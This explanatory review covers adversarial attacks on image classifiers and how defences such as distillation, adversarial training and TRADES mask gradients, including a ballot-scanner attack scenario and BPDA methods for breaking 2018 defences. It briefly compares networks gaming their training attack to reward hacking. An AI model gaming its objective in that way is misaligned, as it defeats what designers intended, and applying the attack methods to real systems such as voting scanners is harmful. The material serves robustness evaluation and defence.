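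The new attack succeeded on 100% of images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with and without distillation, as did versions for two other measures of distance. But the attack has no fixed limit on how much it can change an image, so the size of the changes is a better measure of robustness than the success rate. With random target classes, distillation raised the average ℓ2 length of the changes from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner considered this almost no added protection. The CIFAR-10 figure nearly doubled, but a length of 0.60 spread evenly over the image changes each value by less than three brightness levels.

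They also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. The saliency map attack succeeded less often as the temperature rose, but the average length of the changes found by the new attack had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05).

Carlini and Wagner also used κ to make adversarial examples that transfer well. Between two ordinary MNIST networks, nearly all examples transferred at a κ of about 20. Transfer from an ordinary network to a distilled one reached 100% only at κ = 40, so distillation made transfer harder but didn't prevent it. They recommended testing whether adversarial examples transfer to any defended model, since this test works even when the model provides no gradient. Their main attack is still used, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* describes it as slower than FGSM but often a stronger benchmark.

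### Networks that read ballots

Most American voters fill in a small shape, called a bubble, beside a candidate's name on a paper ballot. A scanner then classifies each bubble as marked or blank. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) studied what would happen if scanners used neural networks for this. In their attack, a compromised printing company prints bubbles that look blank to voters but that the scanner reads as votes. A white-box attack is realistic here because voluntary federal guidelines require manufacturers to publish how their machines classify marks. The researchers didn't attack any real voting machine.

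They trained six common types of model on images of 40 by 50 pixels: a linear classifier, three convolutional networks (a small one with three layers, VGG-16 and ResNet-20) and two vision transformers, a newer type of image network. One dataset contained 42,679 clearly blank or filled bubbles. A harder one added 423,703 artificial images close to the border between blank and filled.

PGD failed on some of these models from the first step. The researchers attacked 500 marked and 500 blank bubbles and counted how often every entry of the gradient was zero:

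- **ResNet-20:** After training on the easy dataset, all 1,000 images gave a zero gradient. After training on the harder one, 23 marked and 156 blank bubbles did.
- **Three-layer network:** All 500 marked bubbles gave a zero gradient after training on the easy dataset, and 498 did after training on the harder one. None of the blank bubbles did in either case.
- **Linear classifier:** No image gave a zero gradient.

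VGG-16's measured robust accuracy under APGD, a variant of PGD, was 0% with a budget of 64/255 but 45.3% with a budget of 255/255. True robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, because the larger budget permits every change the smaller one does.

To find the cause, Mahmood and colleagues chose two similar marked images and repeated ResNet-20's last calculations by hand. One image had logits of 18.5 and −18.1, which gave the wrong class a probability of 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶. A 32-bit number can represent this, and the gradient was not zero. The other image had logits of 49.2 and −48.6, which gave a probability of about 3.4 × 10⁻⁴³. Some processors treat numbers this small as zero, and the researchers found that the network's gradient was zero. PyTorch, the software they used, can also switch to a faster number format that keeps fewer digits. They believe this can make the problem more frequent,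 but it also occurs in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. They did not test 64-bit numbers.

These networks were trained without a raised temperature, but training tends to enlarge their logits anyway. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the correct class's lead grows, even after the network classifies every image correctly. On a task as easy as telling filled bubbles from blank ones, little stops the logits from growing. That would explain why ResNet-20 had far fewer zero gradients after training on the harder dataset, though the number barely changed for the three-layer network.

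Because defensive distillation was proposed as a defence, other researchers had a reason to attack it and ask why their attacks failed. The ballot networks had no defence to make an evaluator suspicious. Mahmood and colleagues believe they were the first to observe gradient masking in undefended classifiers, but Biggio and colleagues had described a milder form in 2013, when near-zero gradients stalled their attack on an undefended malware detector.

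### A loss that ignores the size of the logits

To restore the attack, Mahmood and colleagues turned to the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, which Croce and Hein proposed in 2020 and which the standard test suite AutoAttack also uses. For an image with correct class y, it is

DLR = −(z_y − max{zⱼ : j ≠ y}) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. The numerator is the correct class's lead over its strongest rival. Dividing by another difference makes the loss independent of the logits' overall size. If the first class is correct, logits of 2, 1 and −1 give −1/3, and so do logits of 200, 100 and −100.

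This formula needs at least three classes, because otherwise there is no third-largest logit. If it used the second-largest instead, the numerator and denominator would be equal as long as the network was correct, so the loss would stay at −1 and its gradient would be zero.

A ballot reader has only two classes, so Mahmood and colleagues dropped the denominator and kept the difference between the two logits. This is essentially the untargeted form of the Carlini–Wagner function f, without κ. The loss now depends on the logits' size, but its gradient doesn't pass through the softmax. The table shows the robust accuracy they measured using APGD with each loss.

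| Network and training data | Loss | 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer network, harder data | Cross-entropy | 100% | 50% | 49.8% | 50% |
| | Logit difference | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| VGG-16, harder data | Cross-entropy | 100% | 49.2% | 0% | 45.3% |
| | Logit difference | 100% | 49.5% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, harder data | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
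| | Logit difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, easy data | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | Logit difference | 100% | 99.5% | 50% | 0% |

With a budget of 255/255, the attacker can replace the whole image, so any accuracy above zero means the attack has failed. The three-layer network's 50% accuracy under cross-entropy matches the earlier count. The attack could fool the network on blank bubbles, which had usable gradients, but not on marked ones, nearly all of which had no usable gradients.

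The ResNet-20 results show that a zero gradient does not indicate whether a network is robust. The network had no robustness even at 4/255 when trained on the harder data, but it withstood the repaired attack almost completely at 16/255 when trained on the easy data. However, the version trained on easy data correctly classified only 79% of images when borderline marks were included, which is too few for use in an election.

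Mahmood and colleagues also printed the altered blank bubbles on an office laser printer and scanned them. Printing removed much of the attack's effect. With a change of 16/255, which they judged invisible on paper, the three-layer network and VGG-16 made no errors, while the linear classifier misread every bubble.

An attacker might change the result of an election even if the scanner reads most altered bubbles correctly. The researchers considered a two-candidate race in which 12% of ballots are left blank and the candidates would normally receive 41.5% and 39.5%. They supposed that every ballot carries an altered bubble for the trailing candidate, that the scanner misreads 10% of these bubbles as votes, and that 30% of voters whose ballots then appear to contain two votes submit them anyway. The trailing candidate would then win by 40.7% to 40.3%.

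## Adversarial training with one-step and with many-step attacks

Adversarial training attacks the network at every training iteration and teaches it to classify the resulting images correctly, whereas defensive distillation trains only on unaltered images. How well adversarial training works depends on the attack used. Training against a single-step attack can produce a network whose gradient points that attack in the wrong direction, while training against PGD, a many-step attack, has produced robustness that retesting confirmed.

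### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal of adversarial training as two nested problems:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for the network's parameters, δ for any change within the perturbation budget, and E for the average over labelled images (x, y). The inner maximisation is an attack on a fixed network. The outer minimisation is training, but on the loss that the attack achieves. With cross-entropy, a loss below about 0.69 means that the correct class has more than half the probability. If the worst-case loss around an image stays below that figure, the image has no adversarial examples within the budget.

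Each training step uses both gradients from the first chapter. The algorithm follows the input gradient to alter a small batch of images, then computes the weight gradient on the altered images and updates the parameters. Danskin's theorem justifies this by showing that the weight gradient at the worst-case input is also the gradient of the worst-case loss. The theorem assumes that the loss is smooth and the maximum is exact, and neither is true for neural networks. Mądry and colleagues nevertheless saw the adversarial loss fall steadily during training.

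If the attack misses the maximum, training lowers the loss at the wrong point. In the earlier example with a single input value, FGSM stepped past the peak to a point where the loss was lower than at the start. The training loss at that point would be low, and training on it would not lower the peak.

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that a flexible network can minimise the FGSM training loss in two ways. Its loss can be low everywhere within the budget, which is true robustness, or it can curve so sharply near each image that FGSM steps to a harmless point while the loss stays high elsewhere within the budget. Training can reach this second solution, which they call a degenerate minimum, because the same parameters determine both how the network classifies an image and where FGSM moves it. They compare it to reward hacking, in which a system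 scores well on its stated objective in a way its designers did not intend.

### Label leaking

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) applied adversarial training to ImageNet in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. Earlier work had used only small datasets. They trained an Inception v3 network on batches of 32 images, with half of each batch replaced by adversarial versions. Their attack took one step towards the class to which the network gave the lowest probability. They drew a new ε for each image, up to 16 brightness levels, because training with a fixed ε made the network robust only to attacks with that ε.

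The table shows accuracy on the 50,000 validation images, with ε = 8 levels for the attacks.

| Test images | Ordinary training | One-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 27.2% | 74.5% |
| Ten steps towards the least likely class | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Ten steps away from the true class | 26.4% | 23.5% |

The adversarially trained network did almost as well against the attack used in training as on unaltered images. An attack that took ten smaller steps towards the same class cut its accuracy to 3%, and it did slightly worse than an ordinary network against the iterative version of FGSM. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative examples, but this didn't help, and they suggested that much larger networks might be necessary.

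In "Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale", a network trained on FGSM images classified 88.7% of FGSM test images with ε = 8 correctly, compared with 76.6% of unaltered images. The paper calls this effect label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute the gradient, and a single step changes the image in a simple, predictable way, so the network can learn to recognise the change and infer the label from it. The effect vanished when the attack didn't use the true label or took many steps.

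They therefore advised evaluators to test with FGSM using the class the network predicts instead of the usual true label. Training on such examples helped little, however. A network trained this way scored 40.9% under ordinary FGSM with ε = 8, compared with 37.9% for one without adversarial training. For training, they recommended steps towards the least likely class or a random one. They also re-examined the digit classifier from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and found that it had leaked 79 of 10,000 labels. The effect had gone unnoticed because FGSM had caused far more errors than that.

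Leaked labels may not be the whole explanation, because *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same rise in accuracy when the attack did not use the true labels. It suggests that after one-step training, a small step along the gradient can lower the loss, as in the one-value example, so that FGSM makes the image easier for the network to classify.

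### Examples from another model

Kurakin and colleagues expected their network to resist black-box attacks because it withstood single-step attacks, and the iterative attacks that defeated it rarely transferred between models. Tramèr and colleagues tested this expectation by computing single-step adversarial examples on other networks and feeding them to Kurakin's.

With perturbations of up to 16/256, the single-step attack using the defended network's own gradient produced an error rate of 26.6%, compared with 22.0% on unaltered images. Examples computed on an undefended Inception v4 raised the error to 36.3%, and those from three other networks raised it to between 35.2% and 35.9%. With this method, an attacker who knew every parameter of the defended network therefore did worse than one who knew none. On the undefended Inception v3, by contrast, the attack using the network's own gradient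 produced an error of 69.6%, while transferred examples produced at most 43.8%.

Adversarial examples computed on the defended network were also less effective against other networks. They caused an error rate of 31.1% on Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for examples computed on an undefended Inception v3. If training had only taught the network to resist strong examples, examples computed on it should still have fooled other networks about as often as those from the undefended network.

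Two measurements showed that the defended network's gradient had become less useful for finding adversarial examples. On the undefended Inception v3, a one-step attack reached about 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached, compared with only 7% on the defended network. The average cosine similarity between the one-step and many-step changes to the input, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, dropped from 0.13 to 0.02. The gradient had not vanished as it does in distilled networks, since its average length was 0.17 on the defended network and 0.10 on the undefended one.

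The misleading curvature lies close to the original image, so an attacker can move away from the image before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues used half the allowed perturbation for a step in a random direction and the other half for a gradient step. This raised the defended network's error from 26.6% to 64.8%. Two gradient steps raised it only to 58.3%, so the first step was more useful when it was random than when it followed the gradient. On the undefended network, two gradient steps worked better.

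### Ensemble adversarial training

Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training as a remedy. It alternates between adversarial examples computed on the network being trained and examples computed on other networks, whose parameters are fixed. The network being trained can't weaken the examples from the fixed networks by changing its own loss surface.

They tested the trained networks with attacks computed on other networks that were not used in training. For Inception v3, the error under the most successful of these attacks fell from 40.8% with ordinary one-step training to 33.4%. For a larger network, Inception ResNet v2, it fell from 34.5% to 27.0%, while the error on unaltered images rose from 19.8% to 20.2%.

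By contrast, the same Inception v3 network's error under the white-box single-step attack rose from 26.6% to 43.3%. This was partly because the network had been trained on fewer such examples. But the gradient had also become more informative, since a single step now reached 18% of the iterative attack's loss, almost as much as on the undefended network. Measured error can therefore rise while gradient masking decreases.

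Ensemble training did not make networks robust to white-box attacks. Iterative attacks and the attack with a random first step worked about as well as before. The method suited a 2017 competition in which attackers submitted examples without access to the defences. The Inception ResNet v2 network came first of 70 entries in the first development round, with an average accuracy of 95.3%. Tramèr and colleagues then released it, and most of the leading teams in the final built on it. The winning defence in the final also averaged 95.3%, but one attack reduced its accuracy to 11.8%.

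### Catastrophic overfitting

Tramèr and colleagues also trained a network on MNIST with a random first step added to the attack. It correctly classified more than 90% of the examples from that attack but only 18.0% of those from PGD with 20 steps.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that the details of the random step mattered. Their version draws a starting change for each input value from the full range from −ε to ε, takes one gradient step of size α and clips the result to the budget. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with ε = 8/255 and tested them against 50-step PGD with ten restarts. "Stopped early" means they ended training before robustness was lost.

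| Attack used in training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped early | 70.93% | 40.38% |
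| PGD with seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The zeros result from what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. The network first becomes robust, as the early-stopped runs show, and then its accuracy under PGD collapses within a short stretch of training. Accuracy on unaltered images does not reveal this collapse, since the network trained with steps of 16/255 has the highest such accuracy in the table but no robustness.

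A random start postpones the collapse but doesn't rule it out. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that a random start delayed the collapse on CIFAR-10 from about the 20th pass through the training data to the 70th. A larger perturbation budget also brings the problem back. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that at ε = 16/255, one-step training with a random start reached 22.24% accuracy under PGD, compared with 30.65% for training on ten-step PGD.

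Researchers disagree about why the random start helps. Wong and colleagues thought that without it the network trains on too narrow a set of changes and overfits to them. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* argues that the random start helps by making the final change smaller on average, because the linear approximation behind FGSM is more accurate over short distances.

To calculate the effect on size for one input value, suppose the gradient is positive and the starting change is equally likely to be anywhere between −ε and ε. After a step of ε and clipping, the final change is ε half the time and evenly spread between 0 and ε otherwise, so it averages 0.75ε. A step of 1.25ε, which is 10/255 here, gives an average of about 0.86ε. A step of 2ε always gives a final change of exactly ε. In the table, robustness collapsed in exactly the two settings that always use the full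 budget. This doesn't show which explanation is right, however, because a step of 2ε also removes the variety that the random start was supposed to provide.

*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) gives a third account. In its experiments, one-step training with a random start collapsed after about 15,000 batches. The researchers then left out the random start but switched to PGD for a few batches whenever the network began to collapse. The network collapsed and recovered several times and ended up robust. They concluded that robustness depends on the network's ability to recover, and that the random start helps because it sometimes finds a useful attack direction after the gradient has stopped giving one.

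These studies suggest a random start with a moderate step, early stopping, or occasional batches of PGD as remedies. Early stopping lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about 14 percentage points in the first setting. In each case, someone has to run PGD during training to notice the collapse.

### Training on PGD examples

Mądry and colleagues used PGD for the inner problem from the start. For CIFAR-10, they trained a wide residual network on perturbations of up to 8 brightness levels, using seven PGD steps of 2 levels each from a random starting point. The table shows the network's accuracy under several attacks, including attacks that use examples computed on a separately trained copy.

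| Attack | Computed on the network itself | Computed on a copy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | |
| FGSM | 56.1% | 67.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% | 64.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% | |
| Carlini–Wagner loss, 30 steps | 46.8% | 78.7% |

These figures are what we would expect if the gradients are informative. Attacks with more steps do more damage, and attacks computed on the network itself do more damage than attacks computed on a copy. With Kurakin's one-step network, attacks computed on the network itself did not do more damage than those computed on a copy.

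The size of the network also mattered. A boundary that keeps every permitted version of an image on the correct side is more complicated than one that only separates the original images. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks on PGD examples, the networks learned to give every image the same label, although networks of the same size classified images accurately after ordinary training. This supports Kurakin and colleagues' guess that iterative training needs larger networks.

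Training on FGSM examples with a large budget gave no robustness to PGD in their experiments. With a small budget, the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM finds nearly the same examples as PGD, so one-step training can work. They also warned against relying on FGSM for evaluation. An earlier study had reported 70% accuracy with ε = 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, but any budget above 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can be robust to it.

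Athalye and colleagues retested the CIFAR-10 defence in 2018 with ε = 0.031 and measured a robust accuracy of 47%, slightly above the original 45.8%, so their attacks found no weakness that the first evaluation had missed. They believed the gradients were usable because optimisation-based attacks succeeded on many images. The original evaluation had also included every test they recommend for masking: whether iterative attacks beat single-step ones, whether white-box attacks beat black-box ones, and whether accuracy falls to zero when the budget is unlimited. These results rule out the failures in the one-step experiments, though they don't prove that no better attack exists.

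The retest also included cascade adversarial training, the method from the 2017 paper on label leaking. This method trains a network on both one-step examples and iterative examples generated from a previously trained network. Its accuracy was 15% with a perturbation budget of 0.015, compared with more than 70% for PGD training. Athalye and colleagues also noted that PGD training is difficult on ImageNet, and that training only on ℓ∞ examples gives limited robustness under other measures of distance.

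### What robustness costs

RobustBench, a public leaderboard started in 2021, ranks defended networks by their accuracy under the standard test suite AutoAttack. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) listed the leaderboard's best entries at the time in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*.

| Dataset and budget | Training data | Unaltered images | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
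| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Original only | 92.2% | 66.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | With extra images | 93.3% | 71.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Original only | 69.2% | 36.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | With extra images | 75.2% | 42.7% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Original only | 78.9% | 59.6% |

These figures are more than two years old, and better entries may have replaced them. They show a gain of about 25 percentage points on CIFAR-10 over Mądry and colleagues' network, but more than a quarter of images are still vulnerable to changes of at most eight brightness levels.

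The loss in ordinary accuracy has shrunk on CIFAR-10. Mądry and colleagues' network scored about eight points below the 95.2% that the same design reached with ordinary training. The best ordinary networks that Boytsov and colleagues tested scored about 97% on CIFAR-10, 84% on CIFAR-100 and 83% on ImageNet. The leaderboard's best entries scored about four points lower than these on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and nine points lower on CIFAR-100 even with extra images. The comparison is rough because the network designs differ and the ordinary scores come from samples of 200 to 500 images.

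PGD training also takes a lot of computation, because every attack step needs its own pass of backpropagation. With seven steps, each update takes eight passes instead of one. According to Wong and colleagues, the original PGD training on CIFAR-10 took about 80 hours. They cut this to 69 minutes using techniques from a speed competition for ordinary training, and their one-step method took 12 minutes with the same techniques. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) describes the first use of PGD training on ImageNet, which needed 50 machines working in parallel and three in reserve.

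### A front end that stops gradient attacks

Training with PGD doesn't guarantee usable gradients. Boytsov and colleagues found severe gradient masking in networks that were trained on PGD examples and contained no rounding or other non-differentiable step.

A second network, the front end, was placed before a trained classifier. The front end has a standard design for removing noise from photographs, with convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, and a skip connection that carries the input past these layers to the output. The layers therefore only compute a correction to the image. Engineers often add skip connections because they help gradients pass through deep networks.

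The researchers then ran PGD adversarial training on the combined network but kept the classifier's parameters fixed, so only the front end could change. They used a very small learning rate, around one millionth, and stopped after at most one pass through the data, whereas full adversarial training usually takes dozens. The front end barely altered the images, and accuracy on unattacked images stayed about the same.

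With an ordinary ResNet-18 classifier on CIFAR-10, these were the results for a budget of 8/255:

| Attack | Classifier alone | With the front end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 91% |
| PGD, 50 steps and five restarts | 0% | 88% |
| AutoAttack's gradient attacks | not run | 75% |
| Square attack | 1% | 1% |
| PGD that skips the front end's gradient | not run | 0% |

The Square attack is the part of AutoAttack that uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that raise the loss. The last attack is a form of BPDA. As with the rounded classifier, it works because the step that spoils the gradient barely changes its input.

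Numerical error does not seem to cause the masking. Boytsov and colleagues traced the gradients and found no infinite or undefined values, and only a modest share were close to zero, much as in the ordinary network. A version of PGD that estimated each slope by comparing the loss at two nearby points reduced accuracy to 5%. On networks with normal adversarial training, this version was weaker than standard PGD, leaving a ResNet-18 at 53% accuracy instead of 42%. Estimating the slope over a finite distance may average out misleading detail in the loss surface, but the researchers did not establish how such brief training produces the masking. They found the same effect on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and with several types of classifier.

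The Square attack would expose a single network of this kind. To test whether a masked model could also withstand random search, the researchers combined three such networks into an ensemble that picks one at random each time it receives an image. The random choice hindered the search, which couldn't identify helpful changes because the output varied even when the image didn't. The front ends stopped the gradient attacks; without them, ordinary PGD reduced a random ensemble to 2% accuracy.

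Their most extreme result came from classifiers that had already undergone adversarial training with a small budget of 2/255. They attacked these with 8/255, using 500 CIFAR-10 images:

- **One network with a front end:** Accuracy was 95.2% on unaltered images and 92.4% after all the gradient attacks. Adding the Square attack reduced it to 41.0%, and examples transferred from the classifier without its front end reduced it to 15.2%.
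- **A random ensemble of three:** Accuracy was 94.4% on unaltered images and 90.8% after AutoAttack's gradient attacks for randomised models, followed by the Square attack. The transferred examples reduced it to 18.2%.

The ensemble's measured 90.8% was almost 20 points above the best RobustBench entry at the time, while its true robust accuracy was probably below 20%. The 18.2% was measured on only 500 images, so it has a margin of error of 3.6 points either way, and like any accuracy measured under attack, it is an upper bound on robust accuracy. RobustBench doesn't accept randomised models, so this ensemble could not have topped the leaderboard. But anyone can run AutoAttack on such a model privately, and Boytsov and colleagues report that they were misled this way themselves.

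Testing with larger budgets would also have raised suspicion. As the budget grew, the accuracy of networks with normal adversarial training fell quickly. The accuracy of networks with front ends fell much more slowly and didn't reach zero even at ε = 1, the largest possible budget.

### When TRADES masks its own gradients

TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, is a popular variant of adversarial training and a common baseline for newer methods. It separates accuracy from robustness by minimising

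CE(f(x), y) + β · max over δ of KL(f(x), f(x + δ)).

The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss on the unaltered image. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the network gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for the original image and 0.5 each for the altered one, the divergence is 0.37; if the probabilities don't change, it is zero. The second term penalises any change in the output, even if the predicted label stays the same, and a larger β gives this penalty more weight.

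In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) found that TRADES sometimes masks gradients by chance. They trained two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 with identical settings except for the random seed, which determines details such as the initial parameters.

| Accuracy | Regular run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 53.6% | 55.9% |
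| PGD, 10 steps | 24.4% | 28.7% |
| Square attack | 24.3% | 12.2% |
| AutoAttack | 20.3% | 10.4% |

The unstable network has higher accuracy on unaltered images and under PGD but is only about half as robust. During training, researchers often save the version of a network with the highest PGD accuracy. Doing so here would mean keeping the less robust network.

To measure how often this happens, Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if its accuracy under PGD was at least eight percentage points higher than under the Square attack. With β = 3 and a learning rate of 0.1, all ten runs were unstable with batches of 128 images, seven with batches of 256 and none with batches of 512. With β = 1, every run was unstable at all three batch sizes. With β = 6, one of the thirty runs was unstable. Lowering the learning rate to 0.01 made all ten runs with β = 3 and batches of 128 stable.

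The number of classes seems to matter too. On CIFAR-10, with batches of 256, one run in six was unstable with β = 1, and none were with β = 3 or 6. These results make robustness figures for TRADES unreliable when β is low and the dataset has many classes, unless someone has also run a black-box attack. All the experiments used the same network design.

In the unstable runs, the network sometimes classified adversarial training images more accurately than unaltered ones, as Kurakin's FGSM-trained network had. TRADES doesn't use the true label to compute its attack, although the network's prediction often carries the same information. Li and colleagues think the network reaches a state where gradient attacks can hardly alter its output, rather than learning to recognise a pattern in the changes. When one run became unstable, the weight gradient of the KL term spiked while that of the cross-entropy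 term stayed steady. Li and colleagues also note that the KL term resembles logit pairing, the method in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, which other researchers had found to mask gradients.

To detect the problem during training, Li and colleagues used a quantity called the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). Let x′ be the point where PGD stops and g the input gradient there. Then

FOSC = ε · (|g₁| + |g₂| + …) − g · (x′ − x).

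The first term is the largest value that g · (x′ − x) could take within the budget, so FOSC estimates how much further the loss could rise. For one input value with ε = 0.1 and a gradient of 2, FOSC is zero if the attack has stopped at +0.1, the limit of the budget. If the attack has stopped at −0.1, FOSC is 0.4, because the attack could still move 0.2 in the direction of the gradient. In unstable runs, FOSC rose sharply while PGD accuracy hardly changed.

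Some runs recovered on their own after a difficult batch caused a large change to the parameters. Li and colleagues imitated this by adding random noise to the images in the next ten batches whenever FOSC exceeded a threshold. They also did not save any version of the network with a high FOSC. Across the seeds that had produced unstable runs, average accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 12.9% to 20.0%, about the same as in regular runs. Robustness therefore improved, even though average accuracy under PGD fell from 27.6% to 24.5%.

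*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) includes FOSC in a tool that screens models before running slower attacks, and reports that 92% of the configurations flagged for masking did have it. That figure doesn't show how many masked models the tool missed. FOSC is zero whenever the gradient is zero, so on its own it would not detect the rounding that protected distilled networks and ballot readers from PGD.

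## Nine defences published in 2018 and the attacks on them

Some networks in the previous chapter masked their gradients because of how their training happened to turn out. Other defences contain a component that spoils the gradient in every model that uses it. Athalye and colleagues found such obfuscated gradients in seven of nine defences from one conference.

### How the study chose and tested the defences

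In a talk about the study, Athalye and colleagues counted 13 papers on defences at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. They tested the nine that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. One of the nine was a detector that its inventors had not offered as a defence. In the study, they name three of the papers they left out: two defences with proofs, and ensemble adversarial training, which claimed only black-box robustness.

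The researchers tested each defence under its own threat model, which states what the attacker may know and change. In every case, the attacker has white-box access but can't predict the random numbers that a defence will draw. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they attacked every test image and accepted any wrong label. On ImageNet, they attacked 1,000 randomly chosen images and required a particular wrong label for each. Most of their attacks were adaptive, meaning that they designed each one for a particular defence after learning how it worked. The attack on the detector was an exception because it ignored the detector.

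They sorted the obfuscation into three kinds:

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, because the defence contains a non-differentiable step or causes numerical errors. The rounded classifier in the earlier chapters has shattered gradients.
- **Stochastic gradients** vary from one run to the next, because the defence uses random numbers when it classifies an image.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from very long calculations. The chain rule multiplies the derivatives of all the steps, so 100 steps with a derivative of 0.5 each give about 10⁻³⁰, and 100 steps with a derivative of 1.5 give about 4 × 10¹⁷.

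The table shows the accuracy that remained after their attacks. The ℓ2 budgets are root-mean-square changes per input value.

| Defence | Gradient problem | Data | Budget | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0% |
| Input transformations | Shattered | ImageNet | 0.005 (ℓ2) | 0% |
| LID detector | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 5% |
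| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 0.005 (ℓ2) | 55% |
| PGD adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 (ℓ∞) | 15% |

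Athalye and colleagues count the first six defences as completely circumvented, although PixelDefend kept 9% accuracy. They count Defense-GAN as partly circumvented, and they could not reduce the robustness claimed for the last two. Four of the papers (on thermometer encoding, input transformations, random resizing and PixelDefend) also combine their defence with adversarial training, but the table gives figures for the defence alone. These nine papers from one leading conference show that its peer reviewers regularly accepted robustness figures that were far too high, but they don't establish how often defences fail in general.

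### Running the defence forwards and a substitute backwards

Many defences process the image x with a function g before passing it to an ordinary classifier f. By the chain rule, the gradient of f(g(x)) with respect to x is the product of the derivatives of g at x and the gradient of f at g(x). If g rounds its input, its derivatives are zero, so the product is zero whatever the gradient of f is.

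Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) replaces only the unusable factor. In the simplest case, already described for the rounded classifier, g(x) is close to x and the attacker sets the derivative of g to 1. At a particular image x̂ this gives

∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x = x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at x = g(x̂).

The attacker runs the image through the real preprocessing, computes the classifier's gradient at the result, and uses that gradient to change the unprocessed image. The idea comes from the straight-through estimator, a method for training networks that contain discrete steps.

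The general form works for a non-differentiable step anywhere in the network, even if the step's output looks nothing like its input. The attacker finds a smooth function that approximates the step, then uses the real step in the forward pass and the smooth function's derivatives in the backward pass. The resulting direction is slightly wrong, but usually good enough over many iterations.

Athalye and colleagues found that they often had to keep the real step in the forward pass. Using the substitute in both the forward and backward passes failed entirely against PixelDefend and was many times less effective against thermometer encoding. An attack that uses only the substitute increases the loss of a different model, so its examples may not fool the defended one.

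### Thermometer encoding

Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018), in *Thermometer Encoding*, set out to break the near-linear behaviour that *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* had blamed for adversarial examples. They replaced each colour value x with a list of zeros and ones that fills up like a thermometer as x rises. With l levels, entry k of the list is

τ(x)ₖ = 1 if x > k/l, and 0 otherwise.

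With ten levels, the value 0.66 is above the thresholds 0.1 to 0.6 but not above 0.7, so its code is 1111110000. Every value between 0.6 and 0.7 has the same code, so a tiny change to 0.66 doesn't change the code, and the derivative of all ten entries is zero. At a threshold, an entry jumps from 0 to 1 and has no derivative.

Because ordinary PGD can't work through the encoding, Buckman and colleagues built an attack called LS-PGA (logit-space projected gradient ascent), which searches over the discrete codes. They used it both to test networks and to train them. The encoding alone gave 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, and adversarial training with seven steps of LS-PGA raised this to about 80%. The best previous result against the strongest known white-box attack was 50%. In their own tests, however, adversarial examples computed on a separate network without the encoding reduced the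 accuracy to 67%. This black-box attack did more damage than the white-box one, which should have raised doubts.

For BPDA, Athalye and colleagues used the smooth substitute

τ̂(x)ₖ = min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1).

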